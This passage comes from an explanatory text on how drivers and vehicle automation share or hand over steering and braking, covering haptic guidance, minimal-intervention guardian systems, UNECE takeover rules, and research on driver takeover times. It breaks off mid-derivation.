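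Researchers in Delft tried to prevent the conflicts that arise even on an empty road by dividing the guidance into parts that a designer can adjust separately. They call this the *four-design-choice architecture*. The designer chooses a path that resembles human driving, how much of the steering along that path the motor should do, how strongly it should correct errors, and how stiffly it should hold the wheel to its chosen angle. Leaving out the delays and inertia, the motor's torque is

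$$\tau = \lambda\,\tau_{\text{path}} + (K_y\,\Delta y + K_\psi\,\Delta\psi) + K(\theta_a-\theta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{path}}$ is the torque needed to steer along the path, and $\lambda$ is the share of it that the motor supplies. The terms in brackets correct the car's distance $\Delta y$ from the path and its error in direction $\Delta\psi$. The last term is the spring that Zwaan varied with danger. In his experiment the motor supplied 80% of the torque needed for each bend, but added only 0.15 newton-metres when the car was half a metre from its path.

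Older guidance pushed on the steering wheel only in response to an error, usually one predicted a moment ahead. The design in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) helps even a driver who enters a bend perfectly. The paper compares the older guidance to a teacher who corrects every small deviation and the new design to one who shows the way.

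The researchers tested the new design on sixteen people in a simulator. In the first session, the participants drove without help, and the researchers fitted a computer model to their average path. In the second, they drove with guidance based on that model, with the older guidance and with none. Compared with the older guidance, the new design cut the frequency of opposing torques in bends by a factor of 2.3 and the drivers' own torque by a factor of 3.2. The researchers had left the stiffness term at its ordinary value, so this improvement didn't come from varying the motor's authority.

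This is a much larger reduction than Boink and colleagues achieved by fitting the older guidance to each driver, but the participants didn't rate the new design as significantly more useful or pleasant. They applied only about a third as much torque as when they drove alone, which Scholtens and her colleagues take as a sign that they accepted the help. It could also mean that they were letting the motor steer, the dependence that de Winter and Dodou fear. The experiment included no obstacles, wrong guidance or sudden switch-off that could have settled the question.

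A closer match to human steering didn't always reduce conflict. The model came within 4 centimetres of the average path in right-hand bends and only within 17 in left-hand ones, yet drivers opposed the motor less in left-hand bends. The researchers attribute this to the model's error there, which happened to be towards the inside of the bend, where drivers were about to go anyway. If so, starting with a push in the right direction matters more than following the exact path. But drivers also opposed the older guidance less in left-hand bends, so the bends themselves may be part of the reason.

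A path that suits people on one road may not suit them on another. Zwaan reused the model's settings for right-hand bends from a road with a radius of 300 metres on bends with a radius of 500 metres, where the automation cut the corners more than his drivers did. He found that the match between path and driver almost entirely determined how often the driver and motor conflicted, while the stiffness determined how hard they pushed against each other.

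Making the machine steer like a human can't settle a disagreement between it and the driver about the van. Average drivers either pass the van on one side or wait behind it, and if the machine is set on the option the driver hasn't chosen, its motor will still push the wheel against the driver.

### Changing the driver's command only when it is unsafe

A *guardian* system normally does not try to follow a path of its own. The driver's steering and braking reach the wheels unchanged unless the software predicts that they would take the car out of a *safe set*, meaning the positions and speeds from which it can still avoid a crash. In that case, the software makes the smallest change to the driver's steering and braking that keeps the car in the safe set.

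In symbols, let $u^d_k$ be the driver's expected command at step $k$ of the next few seconds, $u_k$ the command that the car carries out, $x_k$ the car's position and motion, and $S$ the safe set. The software solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\|u_k-u^d_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_{k+1}\in S$$

The function $f$ predicts how the car will move. If the driver's commands keep the car safe, the best choice is $u_k = u^d_k$ and the difference is zero. The software has to guess the driver's future commands, for example by assuming that the driver will keep steering the same way, so it repeats the calculation many times a second.

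Suppose the car needs at least 25° of left steering to clear the van. If the driver turns the wheel 30°, the car steers 30°, whereas under the blend described earlier it would have steered only 10° and crashed. If the driver turns the wheel only 20°, they have still chosen to pass on the left, so the software increases the steering to 25°.

Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues at MIT developed a system of this kind, funded by Toyota Research Institute, and described it in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their safe set accounts for the road's edges and the uncertain future movements of other traffic. The software can change steering and acceleration together, so it might slow the car slightly instead of overruling a turn. They tested it in simulations that included left turns across traffic, overtaking on a busy street and sharp bends on a racetrack. The simulations show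 that the software can find safe manoeuvres in complicated scenes, but not how people react when their car does something they didn't ask for.

Toyota Research Institute presented its own version, called Guardian, as a way to amplify a driver's control without replacing it. It compared Guardian to the control system of a fighter aircraft, in which the pilot commands a manoeuvre and a computer carries it out within the aircraft's limits. The comparison is only partly helpful, because engineers can measure the speed at which a wing stalls, while the edge of a car's safe set depends on what other road users, such as cyclists, will do next.

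Making the smallest safe change to the driver's steering can also produce strange results. If the car could pass the van by steering at least 25° to either side, the safe steering angles would form two separate groups. The software would change 1° left to 25° left and 1° right to 25° right, so a tremor of the hand could decide which way the car went. Designers can reduce this problem by making the software keep to one side once it has started steering that way, or by letting it brake. But if the driver wants the other side, the driver and the software will again be in conflict over the path.

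### When does the machine know better?

Minimal intervention tends to come late because the software waits until the driver's command would be unsafe. The Michigan simulator experiment shows how this can lead to collisions. In its active-safety arrangement, the automation took over the steering completely when it predicted a collision, while the driver's hands stayed on the wheel. Two of the ten obstacles on each drive were visible only to the automation. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the vehicle hit 19 of 66 of these obstacles with active safety, compared with 3 of 66 when the motor guided the wheel continuously.

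The drivers presumably didn't know why the wheel was suddenly turning. When the vehicle did avoid an unseen obstacle, it began to move aside about 9 metres away with active safety and 12 metres away with continuous guidance. The researchers take the later movement under active safety as a sign that drivers weren't ready to give up control. A guardian would change the steering less drastically than this system did, and the experiment had only eleven participants. Still, it suggests that even when software correctly detects an obstacle, the vehicle can hit it because the driver is holding the wheel.

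A guardian must also judge accurately when to intervene. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 manoeuvres by drivers would cause a crash, that the software detects 99% of those, and that it wrongly classifies one safe manoeuvre in 10,000 as dangerous. In 100,000 manoeuvres, it would intervene correctly about once and needlessly about ten times. Because drivers so seldom need help, about ten in eleven interventions would be needless even though the software classifies 99.99% of safe manoeuvres correctly.

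Needlessly steering a few degrees on an empty road would do no harm, but needlessly braking hard in front of a lorry could kill someone. Designers can therefore require more certainty before a larger intervention. They can also run the guardian in shadow mode first to count how often it would intervene needlessly, as with the emergency brake described earlier.

A guardian does have an advantage over continuous guidance when it fails to detect something, such as a van. It does nothing, so the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, unless they had come to rely on the guardian. Continuous guidance keeps pulling the car towards the van, as the participants in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment found with the cylinders. In the worst case, the software steers away from an obstacle that isn't there and towards a cyclist it hasn't detected.

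### From the laboratory to the steering column

JTEKT, a Japanese supplier of steering systems, markets software called Pairdriver that lets the driver and the automation steer together. According to the company, the driver can make a small correction without turning off the automated steering, and so would not have to switch it back on after steering around a pothole. JTEKT also makes the steering hardware that such software controls and has an interest in the software's success. Its descriptions explain what the product is meant to do, but an independent test would be needed to show how drivers cope when the automation is wrong.

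In a car with a steering column, a guardian can't turn the road wheels without also turning the steering wheel in the driver's hands. The motor has to be strong enough to overcome a frightened driver, and a motor that strong is dangerous when the software is mistaken. Steer-by-wire removes this difficulty, because the steering wheel can stay where the driver is holding it. Stephen Erlien developed a guardian for steer-by-wire in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Shared vehicle control using safe driving envelopes for obstacle avoidance and stability* (2015).

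The driver then can't physically resist the machine's interventions, whether they are right or wrong. As with input mixing, the driver needs feedback through the steering wheel to notice them. Without it, a driver whose steering the software quietly corrects in bends never learns that they are taking them badly. But if the feedback pushes too hard, the driver and the machine will again fight over the wheel, which steer-by-wire had prevented.

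### Who is in command of a wheel that changes?

A motor of fixed strength is at least predictable. Suppose a driver with a stiffness of 4 newton-metres per radian aims for 30° while the motor aims straight ahead. With a motor stiffness of 1, the wheel turns to 24°. If the motor becomes three times as stiff, as in Zwaan's design, the same effort turns the wheel to only 17°. In the medium-sized car of the earlier example, this changes the car's position after 20 metres by about half a metre. A driver who had learned how hard to push against the weaker motor would push too little when it stiffened, and would have no time to relearn.

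The driver and the software may also react to each other. In Zwaan's computer simulation, raising the motor's stiffness moved the wheel towards the automation's angle. When the simulated driver stiffened to match, the wheel moved back, leaving both pushing harder with little change in the wheel's angle. A motor that weakens as the driver's grip tightens avoids this escalation, but it can cause an accident by letting the wheel turn too far. For example, a driver may be aiming for 60° to get 30° against the motor's resistance. If they tighten their grip and the motor gives way at once, the wheel turns past 30°.

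The usual way to avoid surprising the driver is to change the machine's authority gradually. Drivers in the earlier experiment with the half-metre threshold disliked guidance that kept switching on and off, so Zwaan used a smooth curve. The motor's torque still sometimes changed abruptly, because a small steering movement can make the time to lane crossing jump. Smoothing the time to lane crossing as well would delay the machine's help.

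Defenders of adaptive guidance can also reply that drivers don't need to know the exact division of authority if they can feel it. A wheel that stiffens near the edge of the lane gives drivers useful information about the road. Zwaan also cites research showing that drivers' arms adapt in a similar way to the time left before the car would leave its lane. This reply is most convincing for a rule that drivers can discover in a few minutes, such as a tight grip giving them control, and weak for software that weighs several hidden estimates.

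Izadi suggests that a driver and a machine could develop conventions, as two people who often carry furniture together do. His software learns from a driver's behavior during disagreements how strongly to steer toward its own path. He has tested this only in simulations so far. A convention learned with one driver might suit that person very well but mislead someone else who borrows the car.

The experiments leave the objection largely unanswered. Zwaan and Scholtens asked their participants about usefulness and satisfaction, and Izadi measured collisions, torques and paths. None of them reports whether drivers could tell how much authority they had at a given moment. To find out, a driver has to push the wheel and see how it responds. With driver assistance, the law generally holds the driver responsible however stiff the motor is.

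## What makes a takeover clear?

Traded control should make it easier to know who has authority over the steering, because only one party drives at a time. But the driver and the automation still have to coordinate when one stops and the other starts.

Suppose a car is driving itself towards the stopped van and the person in the seat decides to pass it. They turn the wheel, but the automation keeps steering too, and the two work against each other. Or suppose the person's knee knocks the wheel as they reach for a bottle. The automation registers the knock as a takeover and switches off, and for a few seconds nobody is driving. The table pairs failures like these with what a design needs to prevent them.

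| What goes wrong | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| The person and the automation both steer, or neither does | One party in command at every moment |
| The person tries to take over, but the automation keeps driving | An action that transfers command every time |
| The person doesn't realise that they are now driving | A signal at the moment of transfer |
| A knock switches the automation off | Protection against accidental transfer |
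| The automation asks the person to take over and nobody responds | A fixed result that the car carries out by itself |

Here the party "in command" is the one whose input decides where the car goes, regardless of who is legally responsible. Some of these requirements conflict, because a takeover action that is easy to perform on purpose is also easy to perform by accident.

### Two pilots at two sets of controls

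Airline pilots have the same problem with each other, since each has a full set of flight controls. Their basic rule is that only one flies at a time. A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* gives the usual wording for a handover as "You have the airplane", answered by "I have the airplane". One pilot offers control and the other accepts it aloud, so both know when it changed hands.

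Most modern Airbus airliners have a sidestick for each pilot, and moving one stick doesn't move the other. By the usual account, the flight computers add the two inputs if both pilots use their sticks at once. If one pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel and the nose neither rises nor falls, much as blended steering can send a car straight into the van. A warning sounds, and either pilot can hold down a priority button to fly alone. Both sticks have this button, so it resolves the conflict only if one pilot lets the other have control.

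People often cite Air France flight 447 as proof that dual inputs are deadly. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left two copilots at the controls, and "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path.

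The Smithsonian commentator thinks the copilots never clearly understood which of them was flying. The junior copilot was supposed to be flying, but the senior one also used his stick at times. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447*, on a website for pilots, argues that linked sticks would have shown each pilot the other's contrary input, which would have explained why the aircraft wasn't responding as they intended.

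Both criticisms are plausible, but a single pilot could have made the inputs that destabilised the aircraft. Dual inputs probably made recovery harder rather than starting the trouble. For car designers, the accident is at least as much a warning about automation that suddenly hands control to people who don't know why as it is about dual inputs.

A less famous incident is better evidence against dual inputs. In April 2022, the crew of an Air France Boeing 777 partly lost control while breaking off a landing in Paris. Dubois reports in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* that BEA blamed opposing inputs by the pilots. The 777's two control columns are normally linked so that each pilot can feel the other's push, but feeling a conflict evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will resolve it.

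Drivers also have much less time than pilots to sort out who is in command. Pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes, whereas a driver 60 metres from the van at 50 km/h has about four seconds. Saying "I have control" would take one of those seconds, during which the car would travel 14 metres. The car therefore has to detect a takeover from the driver's hands, feet and eyes.

### The driving instructor's brake

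Driving-school cars usually have a second brake pedal on the instructor's side, which works without a warning or priority button. If both people brake, the car slows at least as hard as whoever presses harder intends, and neither can cancel the other's braking. This is safe because stopping is nearly always acceptable when one of them has seen a danger, especially at a learner's speeds.

No steering direction is nearly always safe. Turning left might take the car through a gap or into a cyclist. If an instructor grabs the wheel while the learner is still holding it, both are steering, and the problems of shared control return.

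Vehicle rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) treat the brake in much the same way. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system that drives the car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 driver assistance. Under both, the driver's braking overrides the system if it slows the car more than the system does. Touching the brake lightly during hard automatic braking therefore doesn't weaken that braking.

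### How hard should a driver have to push?

Turning the wheel is the most natural way to take over the steering, but the software needs a threshold for how hard the driver must turn it. Regulation 171 limits the force needed to override steering assistance to 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg hung from the rim. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, that is 9.5 newton-metres, nearly twice the limit that the Tokyo researchers put on their guidance. A system can yield to less force, and it may also allow small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. UN Regulation 79, the steering rule, sets the same 50-newton limit for systems that steer in an emergency, according to UNECE.

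An upper limit protects weak drivers but doesn't prevent accidental takeovers. Regulation 157 deals with those by requiring "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override", which must include both a force and a duration. It gives no figure in newtons, so each manufacturer must choose its own threshold and justify it to the testers.

The table uses invented figures to show why this is difficult. It compares a threshold of 20 newtons with one that also requires the force to last 0.3 seconds.

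| What happens at the wheel | Force | Duration | 20 N | 20 N for 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knee knocks it | 40 N | 0.1 s | Switches off (wrong) | Stays on |
| A hand rests on it | 10 N | Minutes | Stays on | Stays on |
| A driver steers round an obstacle | 30 N | 1 s | Switches off | Switches off |
| A frail driver does the same | 15 N | 1 s | Stays on (wrong) | Stays on (wrong) |
| A sleeping driver slumps onto it | 60 N | Several seconds | Switches off (wrong) | Switches off (wrong) |

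Requiring the force to last 0.3 seconds prevents a brief push from a knee from counting as a takeover, but the car travels 4 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 11 metres at 130 km/h. Lowering the minimum force to 12 newtons would help a frail driver take over, but a slightly heavier hand on the wheel would then switch the system off. No minimum force and duration can exclude a sleeping driver without excluding everyone else, because the sleeper pushes hardest and longest.

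Regulation 157 therefore also requires the threshold to vary with signs that the driver is attentive, such as looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or moving their head in a way that suits the driving task. A manufacturer could accept 12 newtons from someone watching the road and require much more from someone looking at a screen.

The off button needs similar protection. The regulation suggests a long press, a double press, or two separate inputs at the same time. Manufacturers also have to ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off, for instance by putting the button on the steering wheel.

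### Taking over by mistake

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, considers how to prevent dangerous interventions by the person in the driving seat. Several of those consulted feared that people might intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. They wanted an "offer and confirm" procedure, which the Association of British Insurers and the research organisation Thatcham had advocated in 2019. The car would offer control and keep driving until the person had clearly accepted, much as one pilot does when handing over to another.

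The Law Commissions point out that someone who steers or accelerates without looking at the road may not mean to take over. They recommend that the British government work through the UN to secure safeguards against unwitting takeovers, and that Britain's own approval rules include them. They suggest, for example, checking the driver's gaze and head movements, and using a steering threshold like the one in Regulation 157.

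This is narrower than requiring an offer and a confirmation for every takeover, and that limit seems sensible. An offer works when the automation needs the driver to take over, but a driver who sees a cyclist that the software has missed can't wait for one.

These safeguards would stop someone taking over without meaning to, but not someone who deliberately takes over and steers into danger. Regulation 157 also partly addresses this. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph allows the system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The system may also delay switching off until the risk that triggered an emergency manoeuvre has passed.

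Like the guardians described earlier, such a system could hold back a driver who is right. The car's recorder must log every suppressed input, so investigators could at least find out that this had happened.

### Taking over only the steering or only the speed

With driver assistance, drivers often take over one part of the driving and leave the rest to the automation. Suppose the car has slowed to 30 km/h behind the van, with its target speed set at 50. The driver steers out to pass. This overrides the steering assistance, but Regulation 171 allows the speed control to stay on. The lane ahead is now clear, so the car accelerates. At 1.5 m/s², it returns to 50 km/h in under four seconds and about 40 metres, while the driver is still concentrating on the gap and may believe that they have taken over the speed as well as the steering.

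Braking, by contrast, turns off the speed control until the driver turns it back on, but the steering assistance can continue. A driver who feels the wheel still following the lane may assume that the car will also brake for the next queue of traffic.

Pressing the accelerator suspends the speed control only while the driver presses harder than the system would. It then resumes by itself.

Partial overrides have advantages. If every touch of the brake ended all assistance, the driver would lose steering support just when they were dealing with something else. At level 2 the driver also remains responsible for everything, so a partial override changes how much work they do but not their duty to supervise. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to help drivers keep track of which functions are on and to prevent the system from switching rapidly between active and standby, but even a correct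 dashboard display doesn't help a driver who is looking at another vehicle.

Regulation 157 treats a partial override as the start of a full handover. If the driver presses either pedal firmly enough, or uses the indicator, the system issues a transition demand. Pressing a pedal switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel, so braking can't leave the car without anyone steering it.

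| Driver's action | Regulation 171 (level 2) | Regulation 157 (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control ends until the driver restores it; steering assistance may continue | Driver's braking takes priority; transition demand, or system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control pauses, then resumes; steering assistance may continue | Driver's acceleration may take priority; transition demand, or system off if the driver overrides it while holding the wheel |
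| Steers past the threshold | Steering assistance gives way; speed control may continue | Whole system switches off, unless it suppresses the input |

### A light that goes out

While a Regulation 157 system is driving, a steady light near the driver's line of sight shows that it is on. The light must change when the system issues a transition demand, for example by flashing or changing colour. When the system switches off, the light goes out and a sound must play, unless the driver has just responded to a transition demand that included a sound.

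In a normal handover, the driver learns that they are in command when an alarm stops and a light goes out. Pilots, by contrast, end a handover with a spoken acceptance. People can easily miss the end of a signal, and in the earlier experiment with the half-metre threshold, most drivers didn't notice when the guidance switched off. A driver who has just answered an alarm is much more alert than those drivers were, but a short confirming tone would be a simple way to remove the doubt.

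Regulation 157 also requires the car to record the time of the handover, accurate to within a second. In the earlier example, the person took the wheel three seconds before hitting a cyclist. If the two recorded times were each off by up to a second in opposite directions, the true interval could be from one to five seconds. The entries must at least show which event came first.

### When nobody responds

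During a transition demand, a Regulation 157 system has to keep driving. It gives a visual warning and a sound or vibration, and must step up the warning within 4 seconds. If the person still doesn't take over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means stopping with the hazard lights on. The manoeuvre can begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand starts, or immediately after a severe failure. The car should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except very briefly or after a severe failure. Once stopped, it can't move off until someone drives it, and the system stays unavailable until the next time the car starts.

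Despite the 10-second minimum, a driver may have less than 10 seconds before reaching a hazard. But for an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop beforehand if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, it would cover 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it would have to ask at least 524 metres before the exit unless it slowed down first.

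When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car issues the takeover demand as soon as it detects the event. The regulation requires sensors to reach only 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which leaves the automation about half a second to react. The automation itself therefore has to avoid the load, whether or not it also asks the person to take over.

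The car must also detect when the person can't respond. It has to issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles their seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. It can treat a seated driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If these signs stop, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before the transition demand begins. A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more before the car began to stop, or about 2 km at 130 km/h. This is acceptable only because a level 3 system is supposed to drive safely without the person's attention.

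Level 2 assistance can't rely on that, so Regulation 171 sets maximum times instead of a minimum. When a driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds, the system must ask them to look back. It must step up the request within another 3 seconds and begin to stop the car no later than 10 seconds after that. This can take up to 18 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 250 metres. The van in the example is 4.3 seconds away, so a driver who looks away at that moment could hit it before the first request is due, unless the system brakes for it.

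### Who is responsible while the car stops?

The Law Commissions recommend two measures for when nobody answers a transition demand. First, the person loses their legal protection when the time to respond runs out, as in the 2024 Act. Second, the car must reduce the risk of a crash, at least by making a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They thought it unrealistic to insist that the car always leave the traffic lane, because even a human driver can't always do so on a motorway without a hard shoulder.

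For a few seconds, the machine would therefore be braking the car while the law treated a sleeping person as its driver. This rule gives people a strong reason to stay ready, but it separates legal responsibility from physical control just when both should be clear. The recommendations do include a defence for problems that the automation causes. The Law Commissions also want companies to disclose data on how often people are likely to miss a transition demand, which would help regulators judge how much the scheme depends on people responding.

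In return, the person would have no duty to take over unless the car asked. Some other rules are less definite. The Law Commissions cite German law, which also requires the driver to act when "obvious circumstances" show that conditions are no longer suitable, and French law, which requires the driver to respond to emergency vehicles. SAE International's level 3 rule about obvious faults covers a sudden tyre blow-out. The Law Commissions note that even attentive drivers often handle blow-outs badly, and that 612 people died in incidents involving blow-outs in the United States in 2019.

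They also warn that a list of such exceptions might consist of whatever the automation can't do, regardless of what a distracted person can reasonably notice. This argument is strong, because someone reading emails may miss a road sign and someone with a hearing impairment may miss a siren. If only the car's request obliges a person to drive, both that person and a court can know when the duty began. The manufacturer then has to build a car that detects when a person needs to take over.

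### Manoeuvres that the car starts by itself

Regulation 171 distinguishes between a manoeuvre that the driver orders, one that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and one that the system starts by itself (a *system-initiated manoeuvre*). The original text left most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, but it included a rule that the car should announce them at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. A later amendment removed the references to these manoeuvres to avoid misunderstanding, because the experts hadn't yet proposed allowing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, all 41 countries present voted for the amendment.

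That changed in January 2026, when the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft new version of the regulation and sent it to the vehicle forum. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, says the draft would, among other things, allow cars to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but would need to keep them on it on other roads, including in towns.

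This removes the confirmation from "offer and confirm". The car now goes ahead if the driver does nothing, so inaction counts as consent. A camera can check that the driver's eyes are on the road, but according to the 2024 text of Regulation 171, such monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind. A driver may be looking at the van without noticing that the car is about to pass it.

If the driver then disagrees, they have to take over halfway through a manoeuvre they didn't choose. The car may already be partly in the oncoming lane, and steering back could make it hit the rear corner of the van. Three seconds' notice would help a driver much more if they were already thinking about overtaking.

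GlobalAutoRegs reports that at the January meeting Norway's delegate welcomed better driver monitoring, but said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Britain proposed in May that the original version of the regulation should also require manufacturers to describe what the system does if it finds the driver disengaged during a manoeuvre. During overtaking, for example, stopping in the oncoming lane would be worse than finishing the manoeuvre.

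### What the drafters left for later

UN Regulation 185, which can't take effect before the end of January 2027, covers automated driving systems more widely than Regulation 157. Like the older rule, it takes account of where the person is looking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the last corrections to the draft concerned a requirement that the driver look at the area relevant to the driving task. Another replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in parts of the text with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording seems to emphasise the state the car ends up in rather than the manoeuvre used to reach it.

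The drafting group didn't regard the takeover rules as finished. In May 2026, shortly before the vote, it listed subjects for future work and asked for three more years. The existing provisions it said needed amendment or improvement included "ADS deactivation", the switching off of an automated driving system. The accompanying guidance covers how the system and its user interact, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it creates no new obligations, so it can't fill gaps in the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) summarises a proposal to extend the steering rules in Regulation 79 to automated vehicles, with transitional arrangements until September 2030.

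The group's list also included transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. Regulation 157 forbids the car to switch automatically to driver assistance when the driver takes over. It allows corrective steering that fades gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again, and it requires emergency braking to stay on. A complete switch-off makes it clear that the driver has to do everything, but it also removes most of the help when the driver is least ready to do without it. Switching to level 2 assistance would keep the car centred in its lane while the driver settled in, but the wheel might feel the same as before, and the driver might not realise that they now had to watch the road.

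## Can drivers take back control in time?

When the car issues a transition demand, the driver may not have looked at the road for several minutes. Researchers measure how soon after the demand the driver's eyes move, the driver looks at the road, their hands reach the steering wheel, and they first brake, steer or press a button to take over. Studies most often report the last of these, called the *takeover time*.

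Takeover time measures only how soon a driver acts. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror first.

### Why an average is the wrong safety limit

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and is probably the largest analysis of takeover times. The studies yielded 520 average times, each for one group of people in one situation. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The fastest group averaged 0.69 seconds and the slowest 19.79. At 130 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in the fastest time, 98 metres in the mean time and 715 metres in the slowest.

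A safety limit set at the average of 2.72 seconds would be too short for everyone slower than that. The standard deviation describes differences between groups, so it doesn't show how slow those people are. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that the collisions are among these outliers.

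The analysis does allow a rough estimate of the slow end. A few very slow people pull the mean of a group above its median, and in the 14 studies that reported both, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, this ratio gives the width $\sigma$ of the curve:

$$e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 0.48$$

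A mean of 2.72 seconds then corresponds to a median of 2.42, and the time by which a given share of drivers has acted is

$$t = 2.42\,e^{0.48z}$$

Here $z$ comes from the ordinary bell curve and is 0 for half the drivers, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%.

| Share of drivers who have acted | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s | About 90 m |
| 95% | 5.3 s | About 190 m |
| 99% | 7.4 s | About 270 m |
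| 99.9% | 10.7 s | About 390 m |

About one driver in 600 would still not have acted after ten seconds, the minimum that Regulation 157 normally allows before the car starts to stop itself. If a million cars each handed over once a day, this would happen about 1,600 times a day. The estimate pools very different experiments, so the last row is only a guess. It may well be too optimistic, because a driver who has fallen asleep might not respond at all.

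### What makes people slower

In experiments that compared drivers with and without a phone or tablet in their hands, those holding one took back control 1.33 seconds later on average. A car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres in that time. Drivers took back control 1.41 seconds sooner after an alarm they could hear or feel than after a purely visual one, although few experiments tested this. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

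People were also one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This makes the results harder to apply to customers, whose first urgent takeover may come after months of uneventful driving.

Drivers tend to take longer to regain control when they have more time. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds. In another, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver couldn't act sooner or that they saw no need to. Earlier reviewers concluded that longer warnings lead to slower but better takeovers. One considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another thought ten seconds seemed adequate.

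The analyses differ on the effect of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that people took about half a second longer to take over when other traffic was present, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times. Both could be true, since traffic makes the decision harder but may also keep people more alert.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the experiments. The same review finds no agreement on a takeover time that would suit all situations. Customers may take longer than the manufacturers' figures suggest, because people who are watching the road and expecting trouble respond sooner than people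 who are reading.

Some cars give hardly any warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars in situations that their automation couldn't handle. One car left its lane 0.56 seconds after asking the driver to take over, and the other 0.47 seconds after. Even the fastest group in the 129 studies took longer than that on average to take over. A driver could have kept the car in its lane only by noticing the problem before the warning.

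### Steering after the hands return

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may still steer badly for a while. In 2014 Natasha Merat and her colleagues at the University of Leeds reported that people in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane after the automation switched off. This was true whether it switched off at regular intervals or according to how long they had looked away. A car at 130 km/h travels about 1.4 km in 40 seconds. An experiment that stops timing when the driver first touches the wheel leaves out nearly all of this unsteady period.

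The car may also respond differently from how the driver remembers. Holly Russell and her colleagues at Stanford University studied this on a test track in 2016. People drove through a lane change, and then the automation took over. While it drove, the researchers changed how far the road wheels turned for a given turn of the steering wheel. The drivers knew about the change, but they still steered differently at first and needed time to adjust.

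In the medium-sized car from the earlier examples, turning the steering wheel 30° moves the car about 2.4 metres sideways over the next 20 metres. If the road wheels turned 50% further, the same steering movement would shift the car about 3.6 metres, and a driver passing the van would go well beyond the gap they had aimed for. A driver who steers continuously adapts to such a change gradually, but one who was reading while the car drove from a dry road onto a wet one has to adapt all at once.

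The best recent evidence on braking from ordinary roads comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using level 2 assistance, and examined 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or followed another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver was responding to the road rather than to an alarm, and acted before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

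Taking over didn't end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This doesn't mean that most drivers braked too late. With a gap $s$, a closing speed $c$ and a relative deceleration $b$, the time to collision $s/c$ changes at the rate

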